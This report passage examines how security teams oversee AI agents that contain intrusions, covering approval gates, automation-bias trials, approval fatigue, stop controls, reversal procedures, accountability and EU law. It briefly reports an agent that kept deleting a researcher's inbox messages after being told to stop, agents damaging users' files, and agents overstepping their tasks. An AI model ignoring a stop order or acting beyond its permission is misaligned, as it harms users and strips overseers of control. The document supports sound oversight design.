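Analysts and agents will often work at the same time instead of taking turns. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied people and an agent editing the same canvas in the design program Figma. Ten professional designers used the first version of the system, in which the agent tracked changes to the canvas without separating the designers' edits from its own. The agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits, and the designers who experienced this stopped intervening while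 it worked.

The second version, CLEO, recorded who made each change. It updated its plan only when a designer's edit conflicted with the plan or indicated a new direction. Son and colleagues then observed 12 designers over 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. In 33.73% of turns, the designers worked on the task while the agent was working, for example by completing one of its pending subtasks or editing directly to show it a change. They gave it new instructions in 26.67% of turns and stopped it early in 7.06%.

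The study shows that people will join in while an agent is working if they have reason to think it will respect their changes. It did not test whether this produced better designs. The two versions also had different participants and tasks, so the added tracking may not explain all of the difference in behaviour. The stakes were low, since a designer can restore a deleted button. During an attack, an agent that reverses an analyst's change could reconnect an intruder.

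The same error could easily occur in a SOC. An analyst might briefly reconnect an isolated laptop to collect evidence. An agent that saw only that a suspicious laptop was back on the network could isolate it again and interrupt the collection. The software should let analysts and agents read the same systems freely but let only one of them at a time hold the right to change a given machine or account. The record shows the holder's name and task, and the hold expires if the holder stops responding. Anyone else can propose a change, which the holder accepts or rejects. A duty manager must be able to override a hold, because an analyst who forgets to release a server could otherwise block its containment.

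At Mercedes-Benz.io, Aires divides incident response into three phases: finding the cause, limiting the effects and resolving the fault. Agents help within each phase, and a person decides whether the work is good enough to move to the next. The team still uses agents only to find causes, so the later transitions are planned but untested. The incidents are also reliability failures, with no attacker trying to stay ahead of the response.

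A cyberattack makes that sequence harder to follow, because the team often has to contain a machine before it understands the cause. If the agent had waited until it understood everything that had happened on PAY-2, the intruder could have kept sending data out. The firm can keep human decisions between phases but let the agent take a small, authorised containment step, such as the traffic block on PAY-2, before the first decision. Two machines can also be in different phases, so the agent can keep searching PAY-1 while Osei decides when to begin removing the intruder's tools from PAY-2.

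## Approving, stopping and undoing the agent's actions

In the manufacturing firm, an analyst must approve the isolation of the payment server PAY-2. The agent can isolate the laptop FIN-23 without approval, and an analyst checks the result within an hour. Both arrangements depend on a person noticing when the agent is wrong and on having a way to stop or reverse its actions.

### What silence means

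An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. With a veto window, the agent announces the action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects. With review afterwards, the agent acts and an analyst checks the action later.

| | Approval gate | Veto window | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The action does not happen | The action happens when the time runs out | The action stays in force |
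| Delay to a correct action | Until someone answers | The whole window | None |
| Failures it invites | The intruder keeps working while the request waits, or a busy analyst approves without reading | Nobody sees the notice, and the team treats silence as consent | A false containment lasts until somebody looks at it |
| Example | Isolating PAY-2 | Resetting 40 employees' passwords at 11 a.m. | Isolating FIN-23 |

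A veto window delays every correct action for its full length, because an analyst who agrees has no reason to respond. At a 10% probability of compromise, a five-minute window on FIN-23 would add £1,000 in damage on average, and would save less than £300 in false isolations even if an analyst read every notice. At night, few people read notices, so most of the saving disappears while the cost stays the same. The window works better for the password resets, where a ten-minute delay does little harm and the help desk may know that half of the affected employees are in a meeting with a customer. A "go ahead now" button also helps by letting an analyst who agrees end the wait.

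An intruder with a stolen administrator account might try to veto the agent's attempts to contain the intrusion. The software should therefore accept approvals and objections only from named responders, who sign in through a system that the firm's ordinary administrators do not control.

Developers who supervise coding agents already mix these methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work and some reviewed the result, and time pressure affected how closely they looked. This is a concern for incident response because analysts tend to have the least time when they receive the most consequential requests.

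Software can approve or reject many requests without involving a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules forbidding actions, then rules allowing them, and sends a person only the requests that neither set covers. The firm's permission matrix and its list of machines the agent must not isolate already provide both sets of rules.

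### What the approval screen must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. (Some reports involved both.)

Better screens help, at least in the laboratory. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and the request is wrong only because of what the agent did several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

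| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

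Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two screens contain the same facts, but only one states their combined effect. That screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so stating the combined effect may not have helped. The volunteers were recruited through social media and were not security analysts.

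Containment actions also have combined effects. The firm's matrix allows three finance laptops to be isolated at once. Each request may look reasonable by itself, but the third could cut off the only person left who can run payroll. The screen should show this risk.

At 2:24 a.m., the request to isolate PAY-2 could look like this:

| Part | What Osei, the on-call analyst, sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Isolate PAY-2, asset 0417. Only the responders' channel stays open. |
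| Evidence for | adm-lewis signed in from a new address; PAY-2 started an unknown program; PAY-2 contacted a new outside address. Each links to a saved result. |
| Evidence against | Lewis may be making a repair while travelling. No unexpected traffic has left since 02:19. |
| Not known | Whether Lewis is working now, and whether data left before the block. |
| What will break | All payments through PAY-2, at a cost of about £280,000 on top of the block. |
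| How to reverse it | Release PAY-2 from the security console, then send a test payment. |
| Cost of waiting | About £3,000 a minute on average, with the block in place. |
| Agent's estimate | 60% likely to be an intruder. Isolation is worth its cost above 56%. |
| Possible answers | Isolate; wait for a named fact; refuse for the rest of this incident. |

If the target changes after the approval, the software asks again.

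The screen shows the 56% threshold because Osei cannot decide whether to act from a confidence figure alone. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulated analysts who escalated alerts only when the displayed confidence reached 70%. They missed more attacks than simulated analysts whose threshold was based on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. When a missed attack was counted as ten times as harmful, that threshold was 9%. The simulation supports the calculation, but no real analysts took part, so it cannot show whether people would follow it.

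Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If Osei could only answer "no", the agent might next propose closing the network segment that contains PAY-2, which would also stop payments.

### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

The best evidence on how analysts treat an agent's verdicts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. Each of 167 professional analysts from outside the company judged 25 real emails. Microsoft assigned them at random to three groups:

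- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- 59 saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
- 56 saw the same order with the agent's verdicts and explanations. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some by changing verdicts and substituting plausible explanations. In every analyst's queue, the agent appeared to have cleared one attack and flagged one harmless email.

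| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Shown the verdict | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, rightly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but those in the last two were. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for those who did not see the verdict.

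Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it, or 3.1 times as many under pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that were attacks. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it considers harmless and that analysts review only the rest. In both cases, this filtering accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%.

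Bono argues that the analysts were not accepting the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without the agent, and they were not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. The extra time is good evidence that they investigated. The false-alarm result is weaker evidence, because each analyst saw only one false alarm. The group with the agent accepted false alarms six percentage points more often, but with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points less often to 25 points more often, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

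The payment scheme may also have increased false alarms in both groups. Analysts earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so they had an incentive to answer "malicious" when unsure. A reviewer who had to justify shutting down a payment server might be more sceptical.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with the agent. But analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would catch none. In the trial, an analyst had to check 20 cleared emails for a 54% chance of catching one attack. A SOC could instead have analysts check a random sample of cleared cases with the verdict hidden, since analysts working without the agent missed far fewer attacks.

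Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement and miss its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine did not flag. Microsoft's trial found a significant effect only for errors of omission, which an approval gate does not guard against. If the agent wrongly decides that the second payment server, PAY-1, is clean, it sends no request and Osei has nothing to review.

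### What such a gate is worth

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 containment actions, of which 800 are right, and reviewers treat them the way the analysts in the trial treated flagged emails. This is only an illustration, because judging an email is different from deciding whether to isolate a server.

| | Reviewers allow | Reviewers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right actions | 704 | 96 |
| 200 wrong actions | 108 | 92 |

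The gate raises the share of executed actions that are right from 80% to 87%. But 96 of the 188 refused actions (51%) were also right, so refusing them is worthwhile only if the asset's threshold is above 51%.

FIN-23's threshold is 0.2%, so an approval gate on laptops would be a serious mistake. PAY-2's threshold is 56% after the traffic block, and refusals save about £4,600 per request. But waiting five minutes for each approved action adds about £17,600 in damage per request, so the gate loses money overall.

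The result reverses if only half of the agent's requests are right. The same reviewers would then refuse 230 wrong actions and 60 right ones, and the gate would be worth about £40,000 per request after subtracting the cost of the wait. The firm does not yet know how often the agent is right about payment servers, which is a good reason to keep the gate on PAY-2 for now.

A refusal can also be temporary. If Osei answers "wait for Lewis's manager", the agent can ask again when the manager replies, so some of the 96 right actions would still go ahead.

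### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run entire sessions without approval about 20% of the time, and do so more often as they gain experience.

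Most of the commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

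Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default. The testers worked in a special environment with nothing of their own at risk, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Even so, 5% is low enough that requiring dozens of approvals in a row probably offers little protection.

People are probably also more likely to miss dangerous requests when these are rare. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and people refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the most basic screen. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people reviewed 18 actions by a simulated assistant and blocked about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Psychologists have found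 that people searching images, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss targets more often when targets are rare.

If this also applies to approvals, reviewers will be less attentive when the agent is more accurate. In Microsoft's trial, one flagged email in five was a false alarm, and the acceptance rate was 54%. That rate may be too optimistic for an agent that errs once in a hundred requests.

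### Remedies for fatigue

In Yan's experiment, one group wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve each action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Some of the rule writers joined later and were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the experiment suggests that reducing prompts does not by itself make people read the remaining ones. Rules help when they settle a decision in advance, as the firm's matrix does for laptops.

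Anthropic's automated check screens the agent's actions before a person sees them, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. In the March tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it hands control back to a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and isolating PAY-2 is such a change. A check can remove obvious mistakes before Osei sees them, but the remaining mistakes may be easier to miss because they are rarer.

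**Batching.** Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may examine plans more closely, or they may have more reasons to want a different one. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. Neither result shows that batching prevents wrong approvals. Batching seems most useful when one piece of evidence supports several actions, such as isolating six laptops that contacted the same hostile address. The analyst should be able to remove one laptop from the list, and an urgent action should never wait for a batch to fill.

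**Seeded errors.** Airports project pictures of fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary searches reduced misses in the ordinary ones. Later experiments showed that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common and was larger when the added targets matched the real ones.

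A SOC can do the same by occasionally sending analysts a fake request with a known error, such as the wrong server or evidence from another machine. The software must be unable to carry out the request, should tell the analyst the answer straight away, and should send no fake requests during a serious incident. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cautions that such tests measure only whether people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It also takes time to collect enough results for a precise estimate. If analysts catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

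*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they make a decision before seeing its recommendation. For PAY-2, the screen could hide the agent's 60% estimate until Osei has read the evidence and entered a separate one. This takes extra time, so it suits expensive actions when a block is already in place. However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount correct advice. If reviewers refuse more correct actions as a result, the approval gate could be worse than having no gate.

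The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so each of these measures will help some teams more than others.

### Stopping the agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to. The stop control therefore has to act on the software that runs the agent's tools.

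What that software should do depends on how far an action has gone:

| State | Example | What the stop control does |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | A request to isolate a laptop that is switched off, waiting in the security console | Cancels the request and any approval attached to it |
| Running | A new rule that has reached five of the firm's 12 firewalls | Finishes the change or reverses it on all five, as the team has chosen beforehand |
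| Completed | The block on PAY-2's outgoing traffic | Leaves it in place until a person reverses it or it expires |

Stopping the agent should leave contained machines isolated, because releasing them all would restore the intruder's access to the network. Timers also have to run outside the agent so that they continue after it is stopped. For example, the block on PAY-2 expires at 6:16, and Hale, the duty manager, still needs the reminder to renew it if someone stopped the agent at 3:00.

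The team must also be able to revoke the agent's credentials during a task. Disabling the agent's account, like disabling an intruder's, may leave an earlier token working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends checking authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. Revocation then takes effect at the next call. The review also recommends that people be able to intervene while the agent is running and contest its actions afterwards.

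The agent needs its own login, because revoking one it shares with analysts would lock them out too. If it has started other agents, revoking its credentials should also revoke theirs. Revocation will not stop a command that the security console has already accepted, so an analyst has to cancel it there.

Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should require a manager. Analysts should also be able to stop only its work on one incident or one type of action, since a complete stop would leave other attacks without a response. The team can test the stop control in a drill by stopping the agent during a simulated containment and timing how long the last action takes to finish.

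### Undoing a false containment

Suppose the agent isolates FIN-23 at 9:40 a.m. because an unfamiliar program has contacted a new address. An analyst approves disabling the user's account as well. At 10:05, the analyst learns that the IT department installed the program that morning. Releasing the laptop immediately would be quick, but it could let an intruder back in or lead the agent to isolate it again. A safer order is:

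1. **Confirm that the machine is clean.** An innocent explanation for one alert does not rule out another problem, so the analyst also checks recent sign-ins, running programs and scheduled tasks. For a server, a second person reviews the result.
2. **Save the current state.** The team keeps the logs and, for a server, takes a copy of the disk in case the repair goes wrong.
3. **List every change.** The agent, Defender and an analyst may each have restricted something. On FIN-23, the list includes the isolation, the disabled account and a block on the new address.
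4. **Correct the cause.** The analyst records the program as approved and corrects the shared progress record. Otherwise the agent may act on the same evidence again.
5. **Reverse the changes in order of dependence.** The analyst removes the block, reconnects the laptop, checks that its security software is reporting, and then re-enables the account. On a server, the database has to start before the applications that use it.
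6. **Check that the service works.** The employee signs in and opens the accounting program. For PAY-2, staff would send a small test payment and make sure that payments held during the isolation go out only once.
7. **Close the reversal.** The analyst tells the users, records the time and the reason, and watches the machine for a day.

The agent can prepare the list of changes and run many of the checks, but under the firm's matrix a person decides whether to reconnect.

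### When the fault cuts off the repair

Every step in that procedure requires the team to still have access to the machine. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update left many teams unable to reach their machines remotely.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was a configuration file for the company's Windows security software, and a bug in the program that checked such files let it through. The software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, so the software tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

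CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that came online later were safe, but many that had already received it kept crashing before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection so that it might fetch the new file in time. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might need a recovery key if its disk was encrypted. For cloud servers, staff could detach the disk, back it up, use another server to delete the faulty file, and reattach the disk.

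CrowdStrike had more than 97% as many Windows sensors online by 24 July as in the week before the update, and about 99% as many by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never received the faulty file, so customers had repaired less than 97% of the crashed machines by 24 July.

Host isolation is normally much easier to reverse, because it leaves the security team's connection to the machine open. An agent could still cut that connection by isolating the server that manages the security software, blocking that server's address at the firewall or disabling the responders' accounts. Responders would then be unable to release the machines remotely, and technicians would have to visit them one by one. At 20 minutes each, 300 laptops would take five technicians 20 hours.

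Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released such updates in stages, starting with a small group. An agent isolating many laptops can likewise start with two and confirm that both are still reachable on the responders' channel before isolating the rest. The team should keep recovery keys and emergency passwords somewhere it can reach when the normal login system is down. It should also practise releasing an isolated machine that no longer responds to the console.

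Windows has since gained a way to repair some machines that cannot start. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes how a computer that repeatedly fails to start because of a known, widespread problem can connect to Microsoft and look for a fix. The fix must come from Microsoft, and disk encryption may still require work on individual PCs, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) points out. The feature would not help a firm whose own agent had blocked the wrong server.

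### Measures that reveal trouble

The team can detect many of these problems from four measures, counted separately for each action and class of asset:

| Measure | Definition | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of the agent's requests that analysts refuse or alter | A fall may mean a better agent or less careful reviewers |
| Reversal rate | Share of completed actions that the team later undoes as mistaken | A rise may mean more false containments or better checking afterwards |
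| Time to reversal | Time from the mistaken action until the service works again | A rise points to slow reviews, missing recovery steps or too few technicians |
| Approval time | Time from opening a request to answering it | Very short times suggest that nobody is reading; long ones prolong the attack |

The reversal rate should exclude machines that the team releases after cleaning them, because it was right to contain them. The time to reversal should end when users can work again, not when someone presses the release button. Reporting the slowest cases beside the median also helps, since one payment server that stays offline all night can do more harm than a hundred offline laptops.

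No single measure is enough to judge how well an approval gate works. In the illustration of 1,000 actions, about half of the refused actions were right, so the 19% override rate is not reliable evidence of healthy scepticism. The reversal rate would be 13% if the team later found every wrong action that its reviewers had allowed, but about 3% if it found only a quarter of them, and the same gate would then appear to work well. The team therefore needs to recheck a sample of both refused and approved actions, using evidence that emerged later.

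In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the fullest screen, which gives a rough comparison for approval time. If analysts usually approve the isolation of PAY-2 in five seconds, they are probably not reading the evidence. Comparing approval times at the start and end of a shift, and for the first and fortieth requests of the night, can show whether fatigue is responsible.

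Analysts' own impressions are a poor substitute for these counts. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If an analyst has approved 50 requests in a row, the team should test that analyst with a seeded error before letting the agent act alone.

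## Who answers for a containment action

Suppose the alert on PAY-2 had been false. The unfamiliar address belonged to a new maintenance server, on which the administrator, Lewis, had scheduled an overnight repair. Suppose also that Osei works for an outside company that runs the firm's SOC at night. Neither Lewis nor Lewis's manager answers the phone, so Osei isolates PAY-2 at 2:30 a.m. By the time Lewis wakes at 8:30 and explains, the outage has cost about £300,000.

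The firm's review also finds that Lewis had entered the repair in the firm's change calendar, which neither the agent nor Osei could access. The product's vendor had also moved the agent to a new AI model nine days earlier and mentioned this only in its release notes. Given the same evidence, the old model puts the chance of an intruder at 35%, compared with the new model's 60%.

A false isolation can happen even when nobody did anything wrong. If the 60% estimate had been accurate, two in five such isolations would be mistaken, and the firm accepted that when it set the threshold at 56%. At 35%, however, isolating the server loses £105,000 on average, and the approval screen would have shown Osei a figure well below the threshold.

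| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Osei, who approved the isolation | The evidence on the screen, and that nobody had reached Lewis | Refused, or let the decision pass to the duty manager at 2:31 |
| Head of payments, who granted the authority | That the agent could not read the change calendar | Had the calendar connected before signing the grant |
| Outside SOC provider | That its night analysts could not read the calendar either | Insisted on access before accepting the work |
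| Product vendor | That it had changed the model, and how the new one scored in its own tests | Given notice, or let the firm keep the old model until it had retested |
| Model developer | How the new model's judgements differed in general, but nothing about PAY-2 | Told vendors about the difference |

Osei had the most direct control over the isolation but the least over the figure used to justify it. Osei is also the only person named beside the word "approved".

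### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper that draws on accidents in nuclear power and aviation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what the technology did, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

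One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that it had received the signal to close. A security console that reports "success" when it has only accepted a request could mislead an analyst in the same way.

The nearest person may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. Osei is easier to defend, having read the evidence and tried to reach the two people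 who could have explained it.

There is still a good argument for naming one approver. If five organisations share responsibility, each can blame the other four. A named person has a reason to read the request, and everyone knows whom to ask about it afterwards. Zeltser's matrix and the design by Fatouros and colleagues both call for a named person.

The name on an approval shows who made the decision, but not who supplied the 60% or who decided that a night analyst could manage without the calendar. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes responsibility for the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community, and concludes that no single actor can make agents reliable. The firm can keep the named approver if it is clear about what the approver answers for. Osei should have to explain the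 decision based on the evidence available at the time, the head of payments should explain the missing calendar, and the vendor should explain the changed model.

### Matching responsibility to control

Philosophers have tried to state when a person has enough control over an automated system to be responsible for it. The idea of meaningful human control came from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on two conditions from earlier work by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven:

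- **Tracking:** the system, including its people, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among its designers or users, who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

The agent on PAY-2 only partly meets the tracking condition. Its threshold accounts for the cost of an outage, which is one relevant reason to leave the server alone, but the agent had no means of responding to another, the scheduled repair. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition is met. Osei understood the evidence but not the new model. The vendor's engineers did understand the model, but they didn't understand the firm's payments. The head of payments may not have understood the evidence or the model well enough.

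Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The third, which is the most useful here, is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Osei had the authority to refuse but less ability to do so, having only seven minutes and relying on a figure nobody had retested and a calendar Osei could not open.

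The first property is an explicit boundary around the situations in which the system should operate, as distinct from those in which it can. The firm's list of machines that the agent must not isolate sets part of this boundary. The second property requires people and agents to understand the situation in compatible ways, which is the purpose of the shared progress record. The fourth requires explicit links between an agent's actions and people who know they are responsible for them. The head of payments, who signed the grant months earlier and has thought little about it since, might not meet this requirement.

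One of the paper's scenarios resembles night work in a SOC. A car drives itself for whole journeys, and its maker advertises this, but the driver must stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. An on-call analyst is in a similar position but is allowed to be asleep when the alarm sounds.

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, and the word "commensurate" does not show how to divide £300,000 among five parties. The principle is more useful before an incident than after one. For each person named in the matrix, the firm can ask whether that person may refuse, has the facts needed to judge when to refuse, and has time to use them. If any of these is missing, the firm either supplies it or moves the responsibility to somebody who has it. For PAY-2, giving night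 analysts read access to the calendar would cost almost nothing and would have prevented the outage.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a SOC agent

If PAY-2 belongs to the firm's Irish subsidiary, it falls under EU law. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act what energy executives should know before August 2026*, providers of these systems must build in logging (Article 12) and design them so that people can monitor them, intervene and override them (Article 14). Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, have duties on correct use, human oversight and monitoring.

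AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025) lists these duties, and Article 26 also requires that the people assigned to oversight have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the principle that responsibility should match control.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to a timeline updated in October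 2026 in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Even then, most SOC agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines that an infrastructure system must meet to be high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must be used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or a network that supplies electricity, gas, heat or water, and its deployer must be designated by the state as a critical entity. An agent used on a manufacturer's payment server fails the second condition and very likely the third.

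The first condition excludes security tools more generally. Under Recital 55 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*), components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission gives cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

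An agent that can isolate machines is a harder case than that monitoring example. The amended Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The new Article 6(1b), in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this route can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

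Lost payments do not endanger anyone's health, but a water company's agent could do so if it were able to isolate the controller that keeps pressure within safe limits. Recital 55 suggests that such an agent is not a safety component, while the article's wording about malfunction suggests that it is. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give its own reading, which does not bind the courts. Keeping such controllers on the list of machines the agent must not isolate reduces both the legal doubt and the physical danger.

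Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance names cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope for regulated products. This matters to a company that sells a machine with a built-in defensive agent, if the law requires an outside body to assess that type of machine. A SOC that buys an agent for its own network is much less affected.

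The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so adding an approver does not take it out of the high-risk class. The date of first use may matter more. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, and that those used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A vendor that keeps replacing the model behind an agent could eventually make a significant design change.

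Fatouros and colleagues overstate what the Act requires of most SOCs. They map their three approval tiers directly to Article 14 and say that the audit log is required by that article and by Article 17 of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Article 14 covers oversight of high-risk systems, while logging is in Article 12. Neither law prescribes three tiers. A bank may still find the tiers sensible for organising approvals, but it should not treat them as proof of compliance.

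The amended Article 4 already applies to the firm, whatever the agent's class. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems, but not to guarantee any particular level. For Osei, the measures could include training on what the 60% means and how often the agent has been wrong.

### NIS2 and DORA

Cybersecurity laws bear more directly on PAY-2. NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers medium-sized and large organisations in many sectors, including makers of machinery and vehicles. DORA, adopted the same year, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that NIS2 remains in full force despite the postponement of the AI Act's rules.

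| | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The management body approves and oversees security measures and can be held liable for breaches of that duty | The management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
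| Fuller report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final report | Within a month of the fuller report | Within a month of the latest fuller report |

The deadlines come from the NIS2 directive as adopted and from DORA's reporting rules. The directive takes effect through national laws, so its details vary by country.

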